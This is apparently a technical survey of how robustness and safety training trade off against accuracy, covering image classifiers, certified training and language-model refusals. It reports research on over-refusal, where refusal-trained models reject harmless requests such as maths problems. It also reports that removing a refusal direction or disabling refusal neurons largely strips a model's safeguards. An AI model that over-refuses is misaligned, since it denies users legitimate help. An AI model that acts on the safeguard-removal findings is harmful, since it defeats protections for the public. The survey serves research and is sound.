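Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a smaller model that differed only in their safety training, and tested both on about 9,000 sensitive prompts from ChatGPT users. The version trained with safe-completions was safer on dual-use prompts and about equally safe on harmless and malicious ones. Its safe answers were slightly more helpful on harmless and dual-use prompts. On malicious prompts, they were more helpful by over one point on a four-point scale.

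The large gain on malicious prompts is weak evidence about over-refusal, because the scale gives a bare refusal 1 point and a refusal with safety advice 2, so a model can gain a point without answering anything. The small gain on harmless and dual-use prompts is the relevant result for harmless users. The helpfulness scores also exclude unsafe answers, so the two versions' averages may cover somewhat different prompts.

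Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's safety policy, compared the two versions' answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. They rated 90% of the safe-completion answers as safe, compared with 87% of the answers from the version trained to refuse. They found the safe-completion answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the other answer more helpful in 30%.

Partial answers work less well as the stakes rise. In the example above, if a full answer to an attacker did 5,000 times as much damage as it did good for a harmless user, even the overview would do more harm than good on average, and the model should refuse. On 620 prompts related to biological weapons, Yuan and colleagues found that safe-completion training made the smaller model's safe answers about half a point more helpful and left its safety unchanged. Graders rated 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers to these prompts as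 moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. But GPT-5 differs from o3 in much more than its safety training, so the method may not account for all of the improvement.

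## Useful cues discarded and irrelevant cues learned

Robustness training can change which parts of an input a system relies on, even when the input contains everything needed for the right response. An image classifier may stop using details that help it on ordinary pictures, because an attacker could alter them. A language model may start refusing requests because they contain words that are common in harmful requests but don't make a request harmful. Both systems then make more mistakes on ordinary inputs.

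### One strong cue and a hundred weak ones

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes an artificial task in which accuracy and robustness conflict. Each example has a label, +1 or −1. One strong feature equals the label 95% of the time and its opposite otherwise. Each of many weak features equals the label times a small number, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1.

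Suppose there are 100 weak features and the small number is 0.2. A single feature has the right sign only 58% of the time. Averaging all 100 cancels most of the noise. The average has a mean 0.2 on the correct side of zero and a standard deviation of 0.1, so it has the right sign 97.7% of the time.

If an attacker can change every feature by up to 0.4, the average moves to 0.2 on the wrong side of zero and its accuracy falls to 2.3%. The strong feature is always 1 or −1, so a change of 0.4 cannot reverse its sign.

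| Features used | Accuracy with no attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Strong feature only | 95% | 95% |
| Average of the 100 weak features | 97.7% | 2.3% |
| All 101, combined for the best ordinary accuracy | 99.2% | 9.8% |

Ordinary training favours the last row and adversarial training the first, at a price of 4.2 points.

Tsipras and colleagues proved that this conflict applies to every classifier. A classifier with ordinary accuracy 1 − δ has an accuracy of at most 19δ under the attack. It can exceed 95% ordinary accuracy only by following the weak features when they contradict the strong one. With no attacker, this helps in the 5% of examples where the strong feature is wrong. But an attacker can create the same contradiction in the other 95% by shifting the weak features. Each point of ordinary accuracy above 95% therefore lowers the limit on accuracy under attack by 19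 points. The proof assumes that no robust cue is more than 95% accurate, which may not be true of real pictures.

Tsipras and colleagues found a similar pattern in simple classifiers of handwritten digits. An ordinary linear classifier gave some weight even to features that were only weakly correlated with the label, while a robust one ignored them. Ordinary training also produced a robust classifier when it was limited to the well-correlated features. Adding the weakly correlated features back made that classifier more accurate on unaltered images but easier to attack.

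### Fragile features in photographs

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, looked for such weak cues in photographs. They define a feature as any function f that turns a picture x into a number, scaled to average zero. With labels y of +1 and −1, a feature is useful if

E[ y · f(x) ] > 0

and robustly useful if it remains so under attack:

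E[ min over δ in S of y · f(x + δ) ] > 0

A fragile feature meets the first condition but not the second. It helps to predict the label until someone tampers with the picture.

To test whether networks can learn from fragile features alone, Ilyas and colleagues made a training set that looks mislabelled. They altered each picture very slightly so that an ordinary network mistook it for another class, then labelled it as that class. A picture labelled "dog" might still look exactly like a cat. They trained a new network on these pictures and tested it on unaltered, correctly labelled ones.

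When they chose the false classes at random, the new network classified 63.3% of CIFAR-10's test pictures correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. In a harder version, they gave all the pictures in each class the same false label, so a network that learned from the visible objects would get nearly every test picture wrong. The new network still got 43.7% right, so it must have learned something real about the classes from changes that people can hardly see. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated both versions in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* and got 62.0% and 33.4%.

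Ilyas and colleagues also did the reverse, rebuilding the training images so that, as far as possible, only the features used by an adversarially trained network still predicted the label. Ordinary training on these images produced a partly robust network. The figures below come from Crawford and colleagues' replication on CIFAR-10, which used the same architecture throughout.

| Training | Accuracy on unaltered pictures | Under attack, ε = 3/255 | Under attack, ε = 8/255 |
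|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.1% | 3.7% | 0.7% |
| Adversarial | 87.8% | 83.2% | 61.6% |
| Ordinary, on rebuilt pictures | 84.5% | 42.2% | 2.0% |

The last network withstands weak attacks but fails against attacks of the usual strength. Crawford and colleagues traced the failure to fragile features that remained in the rebuilt images and that the network learned during ordinary training. Cleaning the data is therefore a poor substitute for adversarial training.

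Fragile features could explain the 6.3-point drop in natural accuracy from adversarial training here, but the experiments show only that these features are enough for moderate accuracy, not that a network needs them for the last few points. Ilyas and colleagues give an artificial example in which a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier exists, but ordinary training produces a fragile one. CIFAR-10's classes are far enough apart for such a classifier to exist there too. If one does, the robust network loses accuracy because it hasn't learned robust features good enough to replace the fragile ones.

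### Crowded networks

In a rival account, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) attribute much of the weakness to how a network stores its features. They start from the idea that a network represents each feature as a direction in the space of its activations, the numbers it computes internally. A layer with 20 units has room for only 20 directions at right angles to each other. If most features are absent from most pictures, the layer can store many more by letting their directions overlap, which is called superposition. Each feature that is present then slightly activates the others. On ordinary pictures, this interference is small enough to ignore.

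An attacker can combine many small overlaps between features into a large effect. If 1,000 features each overlap with a target feature by 0.05, raising each of them by 0.02 raises the target by 1,000 × 0.05 × 0.02 = 1, as if the target were fully present.

Gorton and Lewis tested this on toy networks that compressed 100 features into 20 units and then recovered them. Making the features rarer led the networks to pack in more of them and generally made the networks easier to attack. Adversarial training reduced the packing. In one comparison, an ordinary network had about twice as much interference between features as a robust one.

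Nobody can yet adjust superposition directly in real networks, so the evidence is indirect. Gorton and Lewis applied sparse autoencoders, which try to break activations down into separate features, to image classifiers of varying robustness. The autoencoders reconstructed the activations of robust networks more accurately, which suggests that features in those networks overlap less. Strong attacks also raised the number of active features in the last stage of the network from about 126 to 351. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) describes superposition as sufficient but not necessary for this kind of vulnerability, so fragile features could also contribute.

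The two accounts differ on whether a larger network could be robust without losing as much accuracy. If the useful patterns in the pictures are themselves fragile, a robust network has to do without them, however large it is. If the problem is crowding, a robust network loses accuracy because it can store fewer features, and a larger one might recover that accuracy. The mislabelled pictures don't show which account is right. Gorton and Lewis suggest that the alterations in them activate overlapping combinations of useful features, so a new network could learn from them even if no single pattern in the pictures were fragile.

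Crawford and colleagues found that some attacks exploit quirks of one network that a second network would not learn. They trained four more copies of a network from different random starting points and checked whether attacks on the original also changed the copies' answers. At ε = 3/255, about 40% of the successful attacks on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network hardly affected the copies, compared with 0.2% at ε = 8/255.

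Removing the quirks seems to reduce ordinary accuracy little, if at all. Sharpness-aware minimization, a training method that looks for parameters whose close neighbours also give a low loss, made attacks through quirks much rarer. Earlier work had found that the method gives some robustness to weak attacks without lowering ordinary accuracy. But it left the shared features as easy to manipulate as before. With or without it, an attacker could manipulate them by changing pixels by about 3 steps out of 255, compared with 13 steps for an adversarially trained network. The loss of accuracy from robustness training appears to come from changing which features the network uses.

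### Controllers and brightness

A controller that works from camera or video game images can lose cues just as a classifier can. Korkmaz (2023), in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, tested Atari-playing agents trained with two robust methods, including the one by Zhang and colleagues. Korkmaz altered the screen in simple ways, such as brightening, blurring or slightly rotating it, rather than computing attacks. The paper measures the damage on a scale from 0 (no loss of score) to 1 (a fall to the game's minimum score).

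Adding anything from 3.1 to 20 to the value of every pixel made an adversarially trained policy's performance collapse almost completely, but had almost no effect on an ordinary policy. The ordinary policy also did better over a wide range of changes in contrast, rotation and image compression.

Korkmaz attributes the difference to scale, since computed attacks mostly add fine detail, such as speckle, whereas a brightness change affects the whole screen evenly. Training a policy only against fine detail doesn't teach it to cope with broad changes. It may even make the policy depend more on broad features, if it teaches the policy to ignore fine detail that the ordinary policy also uses.

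One result from the game BankHeist fits this explanation very well. Blurring the screen lowered the ordinary policy's score by 98% on this scale, but lowered the score of the policy trained with Zhang and colleagues' method by only 0.3%. Blurring removes fine detail, so it should have little effect on a policy that already ignores it. But the policy trained with the other robust method, which guards against the same kind of attack, also lost 98%, so the explanation cannot be complete. Apart from the 0.3% loss, every change in this set of tests, on BankHeist and Pong, lowered every policy's score by at least 80%. Korkmaz chose the size of the changes using ordinary policies, and at that size the tests are too harsh to rank the methods.

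Adversarial training can therefore make a policy more sensitive to natural changes, though it does not always do so. The usual measurements miss this loss because they cover only undisturbed screens and attacks inside S, and a brighter screen is neither. A delivery robot that works from noon until dusk encounters changes in brightness every day, so the test of its natural performance should include them.

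### Harmless wording learned as a sign of harm

The fragile features in photographs predict the label in ordinary use, but an alarming word in a request may predict harm only in the training data. Suppose that 2% of harmful requests and 0.1% of harmless ones contain the word "kill". If a fifth of the training requests are harmful, 83% of the training requests with that word are harmful. If one real request in 1,000 is harmful, only 2% of the real requests with that word are. A model that learned to refuse any request containing the word would do well in training, but in use about 98% of the requests it refused for that reason would be harmless.

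Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* that refusal training teaches many such associations, and not only with alarming words. One of their examples is a request for help with a fake testimonial video. The request is harmful because of the deception, but it also contains the phrases "can you help me" and "create a video". Since the training example pairs the whole request with a refusal, the model can learn to associate those phrases with refusing too. Xue and colleagues call them refusal triggers.

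To isolate the triggers, they had GPT-4o rewrite each harmful training request to remove the harmful intent and keep everything else. A request about breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became one about opening it legally. They discarded any rewrite that GPT-4o refused to answer. GPT-4o then produced three more versions, each less similar to the original.

Researchers fine-tuned a version of Llama 3 8B that rarely refused anything, giving harmful requests a weight of 0.2 and harmless ones 0.8. The training raised the model's refusal rate from 3.6% to 71.4% on the harmless rewrites, and from 2.0% to 45.4% on the least similar versions. The closer a harmless request was to a harmful training example, the more likely the model was to refuse it. In a separate test on Llama 2, the harmless requests that the model refused produced activations more like those of the triggers than the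 requests it answered did.

The next table shows how the same Llama 3 model scored on other tests after two kinds of refusal training. The harmless training data for both came from Alpaca, a general collection of instructions.

| | Before training | Fine-tuned on written refusals | Reinforcement learning with a harm check |
|---|---|---|---|
| General user questions refused | 5.0% | 57.2% | 6.7% |
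| School mathematics problems refused | 0% | 95.8% | 0% |
| OR-Bench hard subset refused | 16.8% | 99.9% | 98.5% |
| Harmful requests answered (Sorry-Bench) | 85.7% | 1.4% | 8.2% |

Refusal triggers can hardly explain why the fine-tuned model refused 96% of school mathematics problems. That model seems to have learned to refuse almost anything that did not look like its harmless training data. Refusal triggers better explain the behavior of the model trained by reinforcement learning, which answered the mathematics problems and nearly all the general questions but refused almost everything that resembled a harmful request.

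### Refusals without an apology

The wording of the refusals matters as well as the wording of the requests. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, split each refusal in a training set into a stock statement, such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that", and a rationale that explains what is wrong with the request. They fine-tuned several models on 1,024 general instructions and 256 harmful requests, changing only the form of the refusals. The models had no earlier instruction training, so earlier refusals could not affect the outcome.

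The table gives the share of requests that each model answered. Kim and Kim counted partial refusals of harmless requests as refusals.

| Model and training responses | Harmless, XSTest | Harmless, OKTest | Harmful, AdvBench | Harmful, MaliciousInstruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, statement and rationale | 39% | 41% | 2% | 2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, rationale only | 71% | 60% | 2% | 6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, rationale that names the requested act | 80% | 72% | 4% | 5% |
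| Mistral 7B, statement and rationale | 49% | 55% | 1% | 0% |
| Mistral 7B, rationale only | 75% | 77% | 4% | 6% |
| Mistral 7B, rationale that names the requested act | 83% | 85% | 6% | 8% |

Without the statement, Llama answered 32 percentage points more of XSTest's harmless requests, while compliance with harmful requests rose by 0 to 4 points. On four sets of jailbreak prompts, average compliance was 20% without the statement and 21% with it, and general abilities hardly changed.

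A stock opening probably makes the training task too easy. If every refusal begins with the same sentence, the model can predict that sentence whenever a request resembles the dangerous ones, and a single word may be enough to show the resemblance. To predict a rationale about counterfeiting, the model has to recognise that the request is about counterfeiting. Kim and Kim checked which words most affected the response to 79 of XSTest's harmless requests. For the rationale-only model, these words carried the meaning of the request in 78 cases. For the model trained with the stock opening, they did so in 7, and in 48 the most influential word was a risky-sounding one such as "kill".

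Repeating a phrase does harm even when the phrase has nothing to do with refusing. When Kim and Kim put "Thank you for asking!" in front of every rationale, the share of XSTest's harmless requests that Llama answered fell from 71% to 44%. Using 15 differently worded refusal statements instead of one raised the share from 39% to 55%, still well below the 71% with rationales alone.

They also tried to plant an association deliberately by adding the refusal statement only to training examples that contained a chosen word. When the word was "shoot", the model answered 72% of harmless requests containing it, down from 88%. For "money", the rate fell from 60% to 36%, but it also fell to 42% when the statement was attached to any of the other four words. Only about 6 of those 24 points can therefore be due to the word "money" itself, which is three of the 50 test requests used for each word.

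### Refusal as a direction in the model

Researchers have also looked for refusal in a model's activations. They average the activations for harmful requests that the model refuses, then subtract the average for harmless requests that it answers. The difference is a direction in activation space. Arditi and colleagues (2024) found that removing this direction largely stops a model from refusing, and that adding it makes the model refuse harmless requests. When Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026) repeated the removal on Llama 3.1 8B in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, refusals of harmful requests fell from 68% to 20%.

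Later work found that refusal involves more than one direction, so slightly turning down a single direction may not be enough to cure over-refusal. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) identified cones of directions, with up to five dimensions, in which every direction controls refusal. In 2025 experiments summarised in *Minionese* (2026), Jiachen Zhao and colleagues separated a direction for harmfulness from the one for refusal. A jailbroken model may still represent a request as harmful while it answers. It also seems possible for a model to refuse a request that it represents as harmless.

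Maskey and colleagues found that the direction of false refusals only partly matches the general refusal direction. They gave the model harmless tasks with alarming content, such as judging the sentiment of a sentence that asks how to kill someone. The two directions had a similarity of 0.41, on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 unrelated, and the false-refusal direction differed between tasks such as translation and sentiment analysis. Removing the general direction therefore reduced correct refusals more than false ones. Adjusting the model separately for each task eliminated the false refusals and preserved more of the correct ones.

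Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of hate speech, of incomplete questions and of tasks the model cannot do. Most pairs of directions had a similarity of only 0.4 to 0.6. Yet strengthening any of them had nearly the same effect, raising correct and false refusals together, much as lowering the threshold of a safety classifier would. The choice of direction mainly affected the style of the refusal, for example whether the model cited a policy or asked for more details.

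Correct and false refusals can also depend on the same parameters. Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Localizing Safety Alignment*, copied parts of safety-trained models into versions without that training. In a Qwen-based pair, copying the feed-forward layers, which process each word's representation separately, restored refusals on 19 of 30 harmful prompts but also caused false refusals on 11 of 30 harmless ones. In a Llama pair, the same operation restored 21 of 30 refusals and caused no false ones, though the test had only five harmless prompts. Copying only some of the layers sometimes worked better than copying them all, so at least some of the false refusals can be separated from the correct ones.

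### Training language models against attacks

Several methods make refusals harder to get around, and they differ in how they affect harmless requests. Continuous-embedding adversarial training alters the numbers that represent the words of a harmful request, and latent adversarial training alters activations deeper in the network. Neither method changes the wording itself.

Both can fail in the same way as classifiers of handwritten digits trained with too large an ε. If the allowed change is big enough to turn the representation of a harmful request into that of a harmless one, the model learns to refuse the harmless one. A suitable limit is hard to choose because nobody can look at altered activations and tell whether they now represent a different request, as a person can with an altered digit.

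Circuit breakers, which Zou and colleagues proposed in 2024, target the harmful answer rather than the request. Training scrambles the model's activations while it produces harmful text, so that it cannot continue coherently. An alarming word in the request should matter less under this method, because the answer to a question about killing a computer process doesn't resemble a harmful one. Fiction about a poisoner, or a safety lesson about toxic gases, might still resemble harmful text closely enough to be cut off.

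*Addition by Subtraction* (Dashtbani and Dmitrienko, 2026) addresses a different weakness. In many models, refusal depends on a few thousand neurons, which anyone who can download the model can disable. The paper's method, ABS-Align, gradually switches off these neurons during fine-tuning while training the model to prefer safe answers, so that other parts of the network have to take over. On four models from Google, Meta and Alibaba, it cut the success rate of some attacks by up to 90% and largely preserved general abilities. Spreading refusal through the network makes it harder to remove but gives the model no new information about which requests to refuse. Tests of general ability would not reveal any increase in false refusals, since exam questions seldom sound dangerous.

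The harmless requests used in training may affect ordinary users more than the type of attack does. Xue and colleagues trained Llama 2 to refuse harmful requests even after it had begun to comply. The model refused 51% of school mathematics problems when the harmless data consisted of about 22,000 general instructions, but 1% when it consisted of 248 harmless rewrites of the harmful requests. However, attacks on Sorry-Bench requests succeeded 25% of the time against the model trained with the rewrites, compared with 18% for the one trained with general instructions.

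### Why the remedies differ

If a robust classifier starts using a fragile cue again, it becomes more accurate without an attack, but an attacker can manipulate that cue. In Tsipras and colleagues' task, using all 101 features instead of only the strong one raises accuracy by 4 points without an attack and lowers it by 85 points with one. A language model loses much less when it stops using a bad cue, as the rationale-only models show, because the cue did little to help it identify harmful requests.

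Robust classifiers use too few cues and need additional ones that survive an attack. Language models that over-refuse rely on the wrong cues, so they need training that ties each refusal to what the user is asking for. The usual treatment for classifiers, which reduces sensitivity to small changes in the input, could even make over-refusal worse in a language model, because the model would become less able to distinguish a request about killing a computer process from one about killing a person.

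## Guarantees that cover more than the attacker can do

Image classifiers with a proof of robustness usually lose more natural accuracy than classifiers trained against attacks. Certified training minimises an upper bound on the loss that is often well above the loss from any attack in S, so it reduces accuracy to prevent errors that no attacker can cause.

Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2025), in *CTBENCH*, trained the same seven-layer network on CIFAR-10 in several ways. With ordinary training, it labels 91.3% of unaltered pictures correctly. The table gives natural accuracy, accuracy under attack and certified accuracy, the share of pictures proven to be labelled correctly under every attack in S.

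| Training | Natural, 2/255 | Attacked, 2/255 | Certified, 2/255 | Natural, 8/255 | Attacked, 8/255 | Certified, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 88.7% | 72.4% | about 0% | 78.7% | 35.9% | about 0% |
| Interval bound propagation | 67.5% | 56.1% | 56.0% | 48.5% | 35.5% | 35.3% |
| SABR | 77.9% | 65.6% | 63.6% | 52.7% | 36.1% | 35.3% |
| MTL-IBP | 78.8% | 67.7% | 64.4% | 54.3% | 36.0% | 35.4% |

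Interval bound propagation (IBP) is the basic form of certified training, and SABR and MTL-IBP combine it with attacks. At ε = 8/255, the adversarially trained network and the IBP network withstand known attacks about equally often, but the IBP network's accuracy on unaltered pictures is 30 percentage points lower. A stronger variant of adversarial training reached 79.0% accuracy on unaltered pictures and 42.5% under attack, both higher than any certified method achieved.

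In return for the 30 points, the IBP network has a certificate. For the adversarially trained networks, the verifier (a program that searches for a proof) could not certify any of the first ten pictures within 1,000 seconds each. A new attack might therefore reduce the 35.9% much further, whereas no attack within S can bring the IBP network below 35.3%.

### Interval bound propagation, layer by layer

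IBP gives each unit in the network an interval with a centre c and a radius r. For the input, c is the pixel's value and r is ε. A layer that multiplies its inputs by a matrix of weights W and adds constants b turns these into

c′ = Wc + b,  r′ = |W| r

where |W| is the matrix with every minus sign removed. Most networks then apply a ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero. IBP applies it to both ends of the interval, l = c − r and u = c + r:

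c′ = [ReLU(u) + ReLU(l)] / 2,  r′ = [ReLU(u) − ReLU(l)] / 2

The picture has a certificate if the bounds on the final scores show that the correct label always leads.

Each interval is as narrow as it can be, given the intervals in the previous layer, but IBP records only the range of each unit, not how the units vary together. Suppose an input x lies between −1 and 1, two neurons each copy x, and the output subtracts one copy from the other. The true output is always 0. IBP assigns both copies the interval [−1, 1] and then allows one to be 1 while the other is −1, so its interval for the output is [−2, 2]. Rectangular uncertainty sets have the same flaw, because they include the case where snow falls on both mountain passes at once.

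Suppose this output is added to the right label's lead in score, which is otherwise 1.5. The lead stays at 1.5 whatever the attacker does, so the usual training loss, ln(1 + e^(−lead)), is 0.20. IBP's lower bound on the lead is −0.5, which gives a loss of 0.97. Training on that loss shrinks the weights on the two copies, although those weights never reduce the actual lead.

The network loses nothing in this example because the difference carries no information, but in a real network such differences often carry some. If one neuron averages pixels 1 to 10 in a row and another averages pixels 2 to 11, their difference depends only on pixels 1 and 11, so an attacker can move it by at most 0.2ε. The IBP radius is 2ε, ten times as much. Training on such bounds discourages a network from comparing neighbouring patches, even though these comparisons are useful for finding edges.

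The error also compounds with depth. *Make Interval Bound Propagation Great Again* (Krukowski, Wilczak and colleagues, 2024) proves that it can grow exponentially even in a network whose layers only rotate their inputs. With 100 units per layer, the smallest box around a randomly rotated box is about 8 times as wide as the original. Five rotations in a row amount to one rotation, so the true outputs still fit into a box about 8 times as wide. But IBP draws a new box around the rotated old one at every layer, so after five layers its box is about 32,000 times as wide.

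### Propagation tightness

Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, measure this error with a ratio that they call propagation tightness:

tightness = width of the smallest box that contains the true outputs / width of the IBP box

IBP is exact when the tightness ratio is 1. Tightness is 0 in the example with two copies of x and 0.1 for the overlapping patches. A two-layer linear network with 500 hidden units and random starting weights has a tightness of about 0.056. For networks with ReLUs, the researchers compute tightness for very small changes around each picture, where the network behaves like a linear one.

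Training on IBP bounds makes those bounds tighter, which limits what the network can compute. For IBP to be exact in a two-layer linear network, all paths from a given input to a given output must change the output in the same direction, so that none cancel. If such a network has ten inputs, ten outputs and no zero weights, only 19 of its 100 input-output signs can be chosen freely. Mao, Müller and colleagues compared several methods on a small CIFAR-10 network, including IBP-R, which is adversarial training with a mild penalty on wide intervals.

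| Training | Tightness, 2/255 | Natural, 2/255 | Certified, 2/255 | Tightness, 8/255 | Natural, 8/255 | Certified, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 0.001 | 81.2% | – | 0.007 | 69.3% | – |
| IBP-R | 0.033 | 78.2% | 62.0% | 0.124 | 51.4% | 27.9% |
| SABR | 0.182 | 75.6% | 57.7% | 0.950 | 48.2% | 31.2% |
| IBP | 0.803 | 63.0% | 51.3% | 0.977 | 42.2% | 31.0% |

Natural accuracy falls as tightness rises at both attack sizes, but the effect on certified accuracy depends on the size. At 2/255, the IBP network has lower natural and certified accuracy than the IBP-R network, which means much of its loss is excess conservatism. At 8/255, the methods with high tightness certify more images, so they do trade some natural accuracy for a guarantee.

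Mao, Balauca and Vechev found the same split across more methods. At small ε, they report a perfect negative correlation between tightness and certified accuracy, and the best networks had a tightness close to 0. At large ε the relation was unclear, and networks with similar tightness differed considerably in certified accuracy. They conclude that weaker regularisation (less pressure on the weights) helps at small ε but can hurt at large ε. They also counted the active units in each network. On CIFAR-10, adversarially trained networks could keep more units active when ε was large, but networks trained with certified methods did not.

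If the task is easy enough for the network, certified training barely lowers natural accuracy. On handwritten digits with ε = 0.1, MTL-IBP reached 99.2% natural accuracy, compared with 99.5% for ordinary training, and certified 98.4% of the images.

### Why tighter bounds can train worse networks

An obvious remedy is a tighter bound, which some methods get by tracking which units depend on the same inputs. In one small sum that Krukowski and colleagues work through, interval arithmetic gives a range of −5 to 9, while a method that tracks shared inputs gives the true range, 1 to 3. On an ordinary network, these tighter bounds certify far more images than interval arithmetic does.

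They tend to do worse than IBP when used in training. In *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) trained the same convolutional network on handwritten digits with five kinds of bound, at ε = 0.3. They scored each bound's tightness by how many pictures it certified on an ordinary network over a range of attack sizes. This score describes the bounding method, unlike propagation tightness, which describes a network.

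| Bound | Tightness score | Certified accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | 86.8% |
| hBox | 1.76 | 83.7% |
| CROWN-IBP (R) | 2.15 | 75.4% |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | 69.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% |

If training always found the best weights, using a bound that is always tighter than another could not produce a worse network. The tighter bound certifies everything the looser one does, so the best network under it must be at least as good. hBox is provably tighter than IBP but still came out behind, so the problem must be in the search for good weights.

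Jovanović and colleagues point to two properties that make the search harder. One is discontinuity. Suppose a unit computes ReLU(x + w) + 1, with x between −1 and 1 and a weight w close to 0. Its lowest possible value is 1. CROWN bounds the ReLU from below with a straight line, chosen by a rule that switches at w = 0. The resulting lower bound for the unit is 1 when w is just below 0 and drops to 0 when w is just above it. Gradient descent relies on small steps having small effects, and the gradient does not reflect such a drop.

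The other property is sensitivity. When all the first-layer weights shift slightly, an IBP bound changes along straight-line segments. The DeepZ and CROWN bounds are ratios of polynomials whose degree grows rapidly with the network's depth and width, and this complexity creates many places for training to get stuck. Every alternative to IBP in the table is discontinuous, sensitive or both.

This account fits the results but doesn't show how much each property contributes. The researchers also tried to repair the tighter bounds, but fixing one property usually damaged another, and none of the repaired versions beat IBP. In one small exception to the overall pattern, CROWN-IBP (R) certified 41.1% on pictures of clothing with a fully connected network, compared with 40.4% for IBP.

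### Mixing attacks with bounds

Since tighter bounds were hard to train with, researchers looked for ways to use loose bounds more sparingly. SABR first runs an attack to find a damaging picture inside S, then applies IBP to a small box of radius λε around that picture, where λ is between 0 and 1. Setting λ = 1 gives ordinary IBP training, and setting λ = 0 gives adversarial training. In experiments at ε = 2/255, Mao, Müller and colleagues found that lowering λ from 1 to about 0.4 raised both natural and certified accuracy.

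Another approach combines two losses, one computed from an attack and one from IBP. De Palma, Durand and colleagues (2024), in *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness*, describe a family of expressive losses, which move continuously from the attack loss to the IBP loss as a number α rises from 0 to 1. SABR belongs to this family, and so do

MTL-IBP: (1 − α) · L_attack + α · L_IBP

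Exp-IBP: L_attack^(1 − α) · L_IBP^α

The difference matters when the IBP loss is huge, as it is in deep networks. If L_attack is 0.5, L_IBP is 50 and α is 0.1, the MTL-IBP loss is 5.45, most of it from the IBP term, and the Exp-IBP loss is 0.79. On an 18-layer network, De Palma and colleagues could not tune MTL-IBP to produce more than a negligible number of IBP certificates, but Exp-IBP certified almost 20% of CIFAR-10 images at 8/255.

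These mixed losses no longer guarantee anything during training, because an attack outside SABR's small box could do more damage than the loss accounts for. After training, a slower verifier provides the certificate by splitting the problem into cases according to which units are on or off. This approach sacrifices less accuracy but takes more computing time. With SABR's original settings at 2/255, a quick bound certifies about 46% of pictures, and a thorough verifier certifies 63%.

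Training on loose bounds sometimes does better under attack than adversarial training. At ε = 24/255 on CIFAR-10, De Palma and colleagues found that a network trained with pure IBP classified 16.7% of images correctly under AutoAttack, compared with 15.1% for one trained adversarially with a ten-step attack. Random guessing would get 10%, so neither network is of much use. At ε = 8/255, adversarial training did better, with 40.1% compared with 29.4% for IBP.

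### Comparing whole frontiers

Each of these methods has settings that trade natural accuracy against certified accuracy, and papers usually report only one combination. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) traced a frontier of this trade-off for each method, using an automated search that tried 300 combinations of settings per method and benchmark. The next table compares the single points from CTBench with points on these frontiers, for the same type of network. Each cell gives natural accuracy, then certified accuracy. CROWN-IBP uses intervals for the inner layers and a tighter bound for the last step, and it shifts towards pure IBP during training.

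| Method | CTBench, 2/255 | Frontier, 2/255 | CTBench, 8/255 | Frontier, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 67.5%, 56.0% | 69.2%, 56.0% | 48.5%, 35.3% | 51.0%, 35.4% |
| CROWN-IBP | 67.6%, 57.1% | 76.3%, 60.9% | 48.3%, 32.6% | 52.5%, 34.4% |
| SABR | 77.9%, 63.6% | 80.2%, 64.4% | 52.7%, 35.3% | 56.1%, 34.3% |
| MTL-IBP | 78.8%, 64.4% | 79.9%, 64.5% | 54.3%, 35.4% | 54.2%, 35.3% |

Older methods had been poorly tuned. With better tuning, CROWN-IBP gains almost 9 points of natural accuracy and nearly 4 points of certified accuracy at 2/255. At 8/255, the single points suggest that MTL-IBP has 5.8 points more natural accuracy than IBP at about the same certified accuracy. But IBP's frontier also includes a network with 52.6% natural and 35.1% certified accuracy, which cuts the advantage to 1.6 points. All four methods contribute to the combined frontier at 8/255, and Kaulen and colleagues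 conclude that progress at larger ε has stalled.

A frontier also shows how much natural accuracy is lost to gain the last bit of certified accuracy. At 2/255, SABR can reach 82.0% natural and 64.1% certified accuracy. The MTL-IBP network in the table has 0.4 points more certified accuracy but 2.1 points less natural accuracy. A study that ranked networks by certified accuracy alone would choose the MTL-IBP network, and few users would agree. Repeated runs can differ by about half a point, so the gain in certified accuracy may not be real.

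These are the best figures for this type of network, but they are somewhat optimistic because Kaulen and colleagues followed common practice and chose the settings on the same images used for the final test. When they chose the settings on separate images, the frontiers at 2/255 were worse throughout. Even with the optimistic figures, the gap to ordinary training is about 9 points at 2/255 and 35 points at 8/255.

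### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing needs no bounds on individual layers, because its guarantee comes from a vote over noisy copies of the picture. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that if a share p of the noisy copies gets the winning label, and p is more than one half, no change of overall size below

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

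can alter the result. Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the curve below it. For p = 0.9 it is 1.28, so σ = 0.5 gives a certified radius of 0.64. In practice a program estimates p from a sample of copies, which means that the guarantee holds only with high probability. Jovanović and colleagues note that smoothing works on larger networks than layer-by-layer bounds do, but adds work each time the classifier is used.

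More noise raises σ but lowers p. Suppose a single number describes each picture, with all cats between −1 and 1 and all other animals outside that range. Suppose also that the classifier classifies by exactly these limits. For a cat at 0, the true distance to the nearest other animal is 1.

| Noise σ | Copies labelled "cat" | Certified radius | Distance at which the vote really changes |
|---|---|---|---|
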